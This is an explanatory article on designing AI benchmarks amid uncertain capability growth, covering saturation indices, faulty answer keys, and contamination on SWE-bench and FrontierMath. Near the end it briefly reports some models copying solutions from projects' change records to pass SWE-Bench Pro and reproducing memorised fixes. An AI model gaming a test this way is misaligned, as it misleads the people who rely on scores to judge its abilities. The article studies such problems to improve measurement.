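# Designing AI benchmarks when future capability growth is uncertain

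## What a benchmark measures and why future growth is uncertain

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare AI models. AI companies quote scores when they release a model, researchers use them to track AI progress, and some companies consult them when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

Most of the models a new benchmark will measure do not exist when its makers write it. Those models may be much stronger than today's, a little stronger, or about the same, and the right choice of tasks depends on how much stronger they are.

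### Scores, floors and ceilings

On a quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right. That is the quiz's floor, the lowest score it can register, and a bad model and a very bad one will both score about that. If the answer key is wrong for six of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 94, which is the ceiling. If the best current model scores 70, the headroom (the distance from the best score to the ceiling) is 24 points.

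These numbers are close to those of a real benchmark, MMLU, which tests general knowledge from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts MMLU's practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, barely above guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Two years later GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

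Those scores could have levelled off after 2023 even if capability kept growing at the same pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models the relation between capability and score as an S-shaped curve. The score stays at the level of guessing when capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, climbs with capability in the middle, and flattens out near the top when capability is far above the difficulty. On a standard curve of this shape, equal steps in capability could take a model from 50% to 73%, then to 88%, 95% and 98%, so the last step adds three points to the score while the first adds 23.

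A benchmark's discrimination is the steepness of the curve. A steep curve separates similar models well, but only over a narrow range of capability, and models improve fast enough to pass through that range quickly.

### Three kinds of flat line

A chart of top scores can go flat for at least three reasons. One is a plateau, in which the thing being measured stops improving. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound. Any reasonable measure of speed would have shown this. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses this history as a model of how AI progress might end.

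If aircraft had instead kept getting faster but the instrument's dial ended at 500, the chart would look the same. A benchmark is saturated in this way when its top models score near the ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them, as is now the case with MMLU. The next section covers a numerical index of saturation that researchers have built.

A benchmark stagnates when it gives models of different ability the same score, even though that score is far below the maximum. If a benchmark had 50 fairly easy items and 50 unsolved research problems, every good model would score about 50% for a long time. Similarly, if the dial ran to 1,000 but had no marks between 500 and 900, aircraft flying at 550 and 800 would both be logged as 500.

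A plateau is a property of models, while saturation and stagnation are properties of a benchmark. They can occur together, which makes flat scores hard to interpret. If capability stopped growing, the leading models would score about the same even on a well-made benchmark, somewhere below its ceiling. Their scores alone would look just like those from a benchmark that lacks questions at the difficulty needed to tell the models apart. Someone who mistakes a benchmark's limits for a plateau will be unprepared for the next model. Mistaking a plateau for a benchmark's limits is less dangerous, but it leads people to spend money on ever harder tests for models that are not improving.

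### Four futures

Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, using evidence up to October 2025. Progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and they found the evidence too weak to rule out any scenario or assign probabilities. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

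To make the futures concrete, they extrapolated the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For software tasks, this length had been doubling about every seven months. The table gives their assumptions and results. The number of doublings is calculated from that starting pace.

| Progress | Assumption | Doublings by mid-2030 | Software task length in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
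|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 1 | 4 hours | Aircraft speed |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 5 | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery |
| Continues | The doubling time stays the same | About 8 | 24 days | Computer chips |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | About 16 | Over a month | DNA sequencing |

Eight doublings multiply task length by 256, and sixteen by about 65,000. So a small disagreement about whether each doubling will take slightly more or less time than the last grows within five years into a disagreement about what kind of task belongs in the test.

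AI progress has already exceeded the stalled future, the top row of the table. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month the OECD paper appeared, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. Lee reports a very wide confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, but even the lower end is above the four hours that the stalled future allowed for 2030.

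The Government Office for Science's later *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 for British policymakers, describes futures in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stops. Even the slow scenario includes some gains from better ways of building existing models into products. Benchmark designers should probably still consider a complete halt. Hobbs and colleagues point out that progress could continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop, so the same benchmark could be in use during both rapid progress and a halt.

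### What drives growth, and what could slow it

Scale is the oldest driver of capability growth. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the computing used to train frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and the amount of training data has grown 2.6-fold a year. The cost of that computing rose 2.8-fold a year between 2015 and 2024, so continued growth depends on investors still expecting returns. According to estimates they cite, it is physically possible for training runs to keep growing until about 2030, reaching 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, before electricity supply starts to limit them.

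A nearer limit applies to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Developers could expand this stage very quickly while it used a small share of the total computing power, but once it uses most of that power, it can only grow as fast as the total. Hobbs and colleagues expected this slowdown by 2026.

Better algorithms are a separate source of growth, since they let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of nearly three a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is a factor of six a year, but the two figures come from different methods, so the gap is only weak evidence of a speed-up. Progress could slow if researchers have already found the easy improvements.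 Finding new ones may also require ever larger experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow algorithmic progress too.

Forecasters disagree most about how much AI itself will contribute to AI research. In October 2025 the evidence was thin and mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cited one set of randomised trials in which coding assistants sped developers up by 26%, and another trial in which they slowed experienced developers by about 20%. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that by the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

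More code does not necessarily mean faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much software progress must speed up for overall progress to double. Capability grows through training compute and better software. If the two contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple. If software contributes two thirds of the growth, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

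But software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which output grows with the square root of each, so making software progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Because researchers find the easy ideas first, the labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her very uncertain estimate for the present is about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report for themselves.

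The same square root is the best argument for expecting the acceleration to fade, because it means an enormous increase in research labour produces a fairly modest increase in progress. Whether the acceleration lasts depends on whether each generation of models adds research labour faster than ideas become harder to find and experiments become harder to run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's latest evidence as showing no bottleneck and no strong diminishing returns so far, a period of about a year.

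### The pace in late 2026

Models are improving fast, probably faster than in 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives METR's lower result for all developers together, 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

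Forecasters reacted strongly to the METR assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The METR assessment was their biggest single source, so their forecast adds little independent support for it.

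For someone designing a test, the history of these forecasts may be more useful than the dates in them. The AI Futures Project, which made the forecasts, had earlier published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They expected growth in computing and research staff to slow. Lifland and colleagues infer from the later METR assessment that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Professional forecasters thus changed their estimate sharply in under three months, and a benchmark has to stay useful for much longer than that.

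The current argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and much of what people do at work is not like that. METR's November update to its time-horizon chart included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction also takes judgment, so if this weakness lasts, automated research would still include a step that moves at human speed. Benchmark designers would also face different growth rates for different abilities.

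Companies could also slow down on purpose. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt common capability limits and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, is eager to work on shared measures for this. Such a pause would produce a real plateau in capabilities that studies of computing or algorithms could not have predicted.

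### The design problem

Building a good benchmark takes months, and its makers hope to use it for years. Suppose a team writes tasks that cover four doublings of task length beyond the reach of today's best models, spreads them evenly over that range, and needs six months for the work. If task length doubles every seven months, models reach the top of the range after 28 months and the team gets 22 months of use. If it doubles every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, the team gets ten months. In the OECD's stalled scenario, with one more doubling and no further growth, only a quarter of the tasks ever help distinguish one model from another.

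Harder tasks protect against the first failure but make the second one worse. METR pays people at least $50 an hour to complete tasks so it can measure how long they take, and Lee estimates that one person's attempt at a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If growth stops, that money will have paid for tasks on which every model scores zero, and measuring the small differences that remain between models would take many more tasks near the level they have already reached.

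## How benchmarks saturate and how saturation is measured

Researchers first studied how often benchmarks saturate from the shapes of score curves, and more recently by computing an index from the top scores.

### The shapes of score curves

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva et al., 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, using results from 2008 to mid-2021 from Papers With Code, a public repository. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time. This is partly because the repository lacked roughly two thirds of all record-setting results, but many benchmarks probably never attract enough users to saturate.

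An algorithm grouped benchmarks' curves by shape, using only benchmarks with at least five record scores spread over a year or more. Some benchmarks report several metrics and so have more than one curve. Of the 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

Ott and colleagues note that a curve can flatten without a plateau or a ceiling if researchers lose interest and stop submitting results. This is easy to overlook because a chart of top scores looks the same whether new models failed to beat the record or nobody tried.

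The shape of a curve alone does not show which of these causes produced it. Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve so that its lowest result became 0 and its highest became 1, which makes a curve that levelled off at 40% look like one that levelled off at 99%. Finding the real floor and ceiling of each benchmark would have meant inspecting thousands of datasets by hand.

Each of the 241 benchmarks with late jumps would have looked stagnant halfway through its history, which is a reason not to give up on a flat benchmark too quickly. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on individual tasks is fairly unpredictable, with unforeseen bursts.

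### Computing a saturation index

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) wanted a definition of saturation that anyone could apply to a public leaderboard. Like the definition given earlier, theirs has two conditions: the top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the ceiling. They left out human performance because human baselines are often missing or badly measured, and because a benchmark can still separate models that are all better than people.

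One saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items, the best model scores 92%, and the fifth-best scores 89%.

The calculation begins with the uncertainty in each score. A benchmark's items are a sample of all the items its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a score *s* on *n* items is

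√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with an "effective" size, *n*^0.5, so that the number of items does not dominate the result. The 10,000 items then count as 100. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or 2.7 percentage points, for the best model and 3.1 points for the fifth.

The errors in the two models' scores combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the 3-point gap between the models has an error of 4.1 points. Dividing the gap by its error gives 0.72, a ratio the paper calls *R*.

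The index is exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the best and fifth-best models tie, and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. In the example it is exp(−0.52), or about 0.59. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "very low" when the index is below 0.01, "low" from 0.01, "moderate" from 0.3, "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9, so this benchmark is moderately saturated.

The ordinary standard error, which counts all 10,000 items, leads to a very different conclusion. The standard error of the gap between the 92% and 89% models is 0.41 points, and the gap is more than seven times as large. Statisticians usually accept a difference as real when it is about twice its standard error, so there is no serious doubt that the 92% model is better at this test. A benchmark can therefore separate the leading models clearly and still count as moderately saturated.

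This happens with real benchmarks too. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,000 programming problems, the gap was 3.9 points, about 2.9 ordinary standard errors, yet the index was 0.77, which is high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, as a benchmark that still separates models well, and the gap there was 11.4 points. But with the effective size, its *R* is only 1.23, below the paper's own threshold of 1.96 for a statistically significant difference.

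Some discount is defensible because scores also vary with the random seed and the evaluation setup, and adding items does not remove that variation. But the exponent of 0.5 is a chosen default, not an estimate of the size of these other errors, and the results depend heavily on it.

The table below shows how much difference it makes on five benchmarks for which the paper gives full figures. The last column gives the index recalculated with an exponent of 1, which counts every item.

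| Benchmark | Items | Gap between 1st and 5th (points) | Index, exponent 0.5 | Index, exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated general questions) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99, very high | 0.70, high |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92, very high | 0.14, low |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77, high | Under 0.001, very low |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55, moderate | Under 0.001, very low |
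| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22, low | Under 0.001, very low |

All five benchmarks change category, and their order stays the same. The index is therefore a decent way to rank benchmarks by how tightly their leaders cluster, but a count of "saturated" benchmarks means little unless the exponent is reported with it.

### The missing ceiling

The definition of saturation has two conditions, but the index measures only one. It leaves out whether the top score is close to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is at the ceiling by definition, whether it scores 30% or 99%.

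LiveBench, for example, has a saturation index of 0.99, close to the maximum, although its leading models answered only about 79% of questions correctly. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation, but the index places LiveBench in the category of very high saturation. According to conference slides by Akhtar and Reuel (2026), the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, also stagnated, then began to separate models again after a breakthrough in how models were built. A designer cannot tell from an index of 0.99 whether to expect that kind of recovery.

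If the gap between two scores stays the same, the index falls as the scores approach 100%. This is because the term *s*(1 − *s*) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 100%, so the estimated error shrinks too. On a benchmark of 10,000 items, scores of 53% and 50% give an index of 0.84, scores of 92% and 89% give 0.59, and scores of 99% and 96% give 0.16. This makes sense as a measure of noise, since a model that gets 1% of items wrong makes a quarter as many mistakes as one that gets 4% wrong. But the index is lowest in the third case, where a better model has almost no room to score higher.

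Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, avoid this problem by scoring headroom and discrimination separately. They used developer-reported results for 117 models on 158 benchmarks. Their headroom score is mostly one minus the average score, weighted toward stronger models, plus a small adjustment for how fast scores are rising. Their discrimination score combines the spread of the middle 80% of scores with the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range.

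Headroom and discrimination are only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Tau2-bench-Telecom, a test of customer-service agents, scored 0.90 for discrimination but only 0.11 for headroom. ZeroBench, a very hard visual test, scored 0.87 for headroom and 0.52 for discrimination. As Zhu and colleagues explain, if every model improves by the same amount, the spread stays the same while the headroom shrinks. Headroom is large but the spread is small when every model scores near the floor.

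Another weakness of their discrimination score is that it covers all the models, not just the leaders. A benchmark on which the five best models tie can still score well if weaker models are spread out below them. The score also doesn't account for the number of items. HumanEval, an old set of short programming tasks, got a perfect mark for separating pairs of models, but only four models had reported results on it.

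Neither measure is enough to judge whether a benchmark can still rank frontier models. A more useful report would give the gap between the leading models in ordinary standard errors, the best score, and an estimate of the true ceiling that allows for faulty items. If the gap is small and the best score is far below that ceiling, someone has to look at the items to find out whether the benchmark has stagnated or the models have stopped improving.

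### What predicts saturation

The main purpose of the index was to find out which kinds of benchmark last. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They mostly kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, and added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers then recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

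Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, including 14 at 0.9 or above. The table gives the results for each property, where "saturated" means high or very high on the index.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private test data | 8 private, 52 public | No meaningful difference |
| Open-ended answers | 31 open-ended, 28 with fixed choices | No meaningful difference |
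| Templated questions | 14 templated, 46 not | No significant difference (*p* = 0.10) |
| Languages | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Who wrote the items | Experts, crowd workers, programs | Expert-written ones less saturated at similar ages |
| Known flaws in the data | 40 with, 20 without | Flawed ones more saturated, but about 21 months older on average |
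| Popularity | Citations and use in developers' reports | No significant link once age is taken into account |
| Age | Under two years against over five | 43% against 55% saturated, a trend that is not significant |
| Test size | All 60 | Larger tests less saturated |

Akhtar and colleagues' finding about private data has attracted the most attention, and the evidence for it is thin. They say they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones, but eight private benchmarks are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. Their conclusion is still plausible, because hiding the test items stops models from memorising them but doesn't stop them from getting better at the subject.

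Private data also helps prevent contamination from inflating scores while a benchmark is in use. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced in October that 60% of its main index is now based on private test sets or held-out answers. This is a sensible precaution even if it doesn't make the tests last any longer.

Open-ended and fixed-choice benchmarks were equally saturated. The two groups were about the same age and nearly equal in number, so this comparison is better than the one for private data. For templates, the *p*-value of 0.10 means that a difference this large would occur about one time in ten if templates had no effect. With only 14 templated benchmarks, this result leaves open whether templates affect saturation.

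Akhtar and colleagues report that expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowd-written ones of comparable age, which is the most encouraging result for designers. Comparing benchmarks of similar age matters because crowd workers wrote many of the older ones, which have had longer to saturate. They cite ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, as tests that have resisted saturation for years. Expert-written tests may last longer simply because experts write harder questions. Expert authorship doesn't guarantee low saturation, since their data lists MATH-500 as expert-written and its index is 0.92.

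The age trend is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The average index was 0.51 for benchmarks under two years old, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for those over five years old. For someone planning a benchmark, it may be more useful to know that 43% of young benchmarks were already saturated. The study measured each benchmark only once, so it shows how saturated the old ones are now but not how quickly they became saturated. Some may have saturated in their first year.

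Akhtar and colleagues attribute the link between a benchmark's age and its saturation to exposure. Developers tune their models against the same test for years, and its questions or close variants enter training data. But older benchmarks were also written for weaker models, so ordinary growth in capability would produce the same trend. Data from a single point in time cannot distinguish the two explanations. They could be distinguished if capability stopped growing, because scores would then keep converging if exposure were the cause but not if capability growth were.

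New models are also often missing from old leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards are out of date. This is partly because developers drop older tests from their reports, as they did with MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) says that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no MATH-500 scores either. It also cautions that a missing score does not prove saturation, because a developer may leave a test out to save money or to look better. Whatever the reason, the top five models on such a leaderboard may no longer be frontier models.

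### The effect of test size

Larger tests were less saturated, even when Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together. But the formula for the index includes the number of items, so some of this relationship is arithmetic. With the earlier scores of 92% and 89%, the index is 0.95 for 100 items, 0.85 for 1,000, 0.59 for 10,000 and 0.19 for 100,000. The category goes from very high to low even though the models and their scores are the same.

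The paper's regression, which predicts the index from age, size and the other properties, accounts for 88% of the variation between benchmarks. Including test size as a predictor inflates this figure, because size is also used to calculate the index. The regression was also evaluated on the same 60 benchmarks it was fitted to, and it uses many properties and interactions between them, so its fit is not evidence that it could predict how long a new benchmark will last.

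A larger benchmark can detect smaller differences between models. Under the usual formula, quadrupling the number of items halves the standard error. This helps most when models have similar abilities and still fail a good share of the items. But if the best models can already answer every sound question of a given kind, adding 10,000 more of the same kind will show only that they are tied.

The regression omits an obvious predictor, the benchmark's difficulty at release. The researchers did record the best score in each benchmark's original paper. These were 6.9% for MATH-500 in March 2021 and 38.8% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in November 2023. In their leaderboard data, the best scores had risen to 99.2% on MATH-500 and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, the latter in about two years. Two cases prove little, but an analysis of starting scores across all 60 benchmarks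 would have directly informed how difficult a new benchmark should be. The properties the study did test mostly concern how items are written, stored and answered, and adjusting them is no substitute for choosing the right difficulty.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is neutral in itself. If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task. Saturation becomes a problem when scores converge because the test is too small, too shallow or too narrow to show differences that still exist between models.

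Whether saturation matters also depends on who is using the test. MMLU and MATH-500 no longer separate the leading models, but *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* found that Indian models have their strongest results on these tests. A developer whose model is some way behind the frontier can still use them to measure its progress without writing new questions.

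A benchmark can measure more than accuracy, even for the leading systems. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* makes this case with CORE-Bench, on which AI agents try to reproduce the results of published research. Once accuracy had saturated, the researchers measured how efficient and reliable the agents were, how much of their success came from the model and how much from the software around it, and how much they helped people. They also built a separate set of tasks unlike the original ones. Unfamiliar tasks are an especially useful check because a model that has mastered a skill should keep most of its score on them.

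Regulators have more reason to worry about saturation than most users because, as Akhtar and Reuel point out, official lists of benchmarks often cannot change as fast as benchmarks become outdated. They think the worst case is a saturated benchmark that never measured the right thing, because its high scores make an open question about a model's abilities look settled.

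## Why scores can level off or rise when capability does not

A benchmark score depends not only on the model's capability but also on the answer key, the grader, the model's training data, and the tools and computing power available during the test. Faults in any of these can keep scores flat while models improve, or raise scores while models stay the same. Neither the saturation index nor a chart of record scores corrects for these faults.

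### Hidden ceilings

Errors in the answer key, such as those in MMLU, lower a benchmark's ceiling, as do questions that omit essential information. If 8% of the items are unanswerable for these reasons, a model that scores 90% has solved 90 of every 92 answerable items, or about 98%. A successor that scores 91% has halved the remaining errors on answerable items, though its score rose by only one point.

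A grader that rejects correct answers lowers the ceiling in the same way. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check the failures of frontier models on six physics benchmarks. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight *P*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered *P*/(3√6). The answer key gave √6*P*/18, which is equal, but the grader compares how the two expressions are written, so it gave no credit.

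The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on four of the benchmarks before and after the physicists' corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics (advanced exercises) | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | Replaced a grader that missed equivalent answers |
| HLE-Physics (from Humanity's Last Exam) | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | Removed faulty questions |
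| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | Repaired 29 questions |
| CritPt (research-level problems) | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | Used a new answer key and grader |

CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because nearly all the questions were kept and the grader was the same both times. For HLE-Physics, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed the faulty ones. The original score amounts to about 96 correct answers, which is 82% of the 116 remaining questions, so the removals alone could account for the whole rise.

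Removing the questions is fair if they were faulty, but any faulty questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed are still in the set. The method also favours the model whose failures the physicists examined. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 were tied at 47%, and afterwards GPT-5.6 Sol led by three points. An audit meant to compare models should therefore include questions that each of them passed.

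FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take mathematicians hours or days, also had a hidden ceiling. At its release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that, by October 2025, models had collectively solved 57% of the main set at least once. Epoch AI guessed that they would solve less than 70% even with unlimited attempts. For the remaining 30%, it assumed that up to 10% of the problems contained errors and that the other 20% were too hard for the models of the day.

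In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that an audit had found errors in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals among the 300 problems in the main set. The other 57% were unchanged, and models had already solved the same share of problems. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but much of the apparent difficulty was probably due to errors.

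OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a score of 35% for the model on the hardest tier before the correction, while The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 afterwards. Some of the difference may come from how the two tests were run. Epoch AI notes that the ranking of models barely changed, so a benchmark with many faulty items can still rank models while badly misstating how much room for improvement is left.

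Hard benchmarks are especially prone to faulty items. To leave room for scores to rise, designers often keep only the items that current models fail, which include nearly all the faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong answers, and a model fails all of those plus 10% of the 950 sound items. Keeping only the failures leaves 145 items and raises the faulty share from 5% to 34%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined this problem in ImageNet-Hard, a test of image recognition. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images that the study's checks flagged as mislabelled.

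The remedy is to check every item before release, which AI now makes easier. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran an AI auditor on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them, ranging from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment. These figures are rough. On two scientific benchmarks, only 41% and 50% of the auditor's findings strictly matched faults listed by experts, though such lists are rarely complete. The auditor did find 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had fixed independently, so it is useful for deciding which items people should examine first.

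### SWE-bench Verified

Several faults affect SWE-bench Verified at once. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the code from before the problem was fixed, and must write its own fix. To pass, that fix must satisfy hidden tests, mostly written for the original human fix. To remove unfair tasks, three software engineers reviewed each one before the benchmark's release in August 2024.

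Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

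In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the report never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, often because the human-written fix addressed several reports at once.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model scoring 80.9% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If a model scoring 80.9% had passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it would have solved 89% of the sound ones. A score of 80.9% could therefore mean that the benchmark was nearly exhausted, or that the best model was still failing about one sound task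 in nine.

When a test requires a name that the task description doesn't mention, the most likely way for a model to pass is to have seen the fix. On a task from Django, a web framework, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that version 4.1 might have introduced a parameter called `edit_only`. The tests required that parameter, but the description did not clearly specify it.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone.

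This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the answers. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that recent gains increasingly came from such exposure, because OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorised or how many points this added. The unfair tests lowered scores and contamination raised them, both by unknown amounts. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

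Top scores on the 731 public tasks in the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

If every broken task had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix would pass. Human reviewers chose this fault more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100% gives the highest possible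 score only if every fault makes a task impossible, so auditors should report separately how many faults make a task harder and how many make it easier.

### Contamination and training to the test

Memorised answers raise a model's score on public items without helping it with new ones. The most direct way to measure this is to compare the model's scores on public items with its scores on similar items that developers have never seen.

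OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI holds back the rest, so a model's scores on the two groups can be compared. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the accessible problems in the main set and 42% of the held-out ones. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

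The held-out sets are too small for this to rule out contamination. The main one has 53 problems, so the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points. Detecting a contamination effect of five points would take roughly 800 problems in each group, so designers who want to test for contamination this way need to write far more held-out items.

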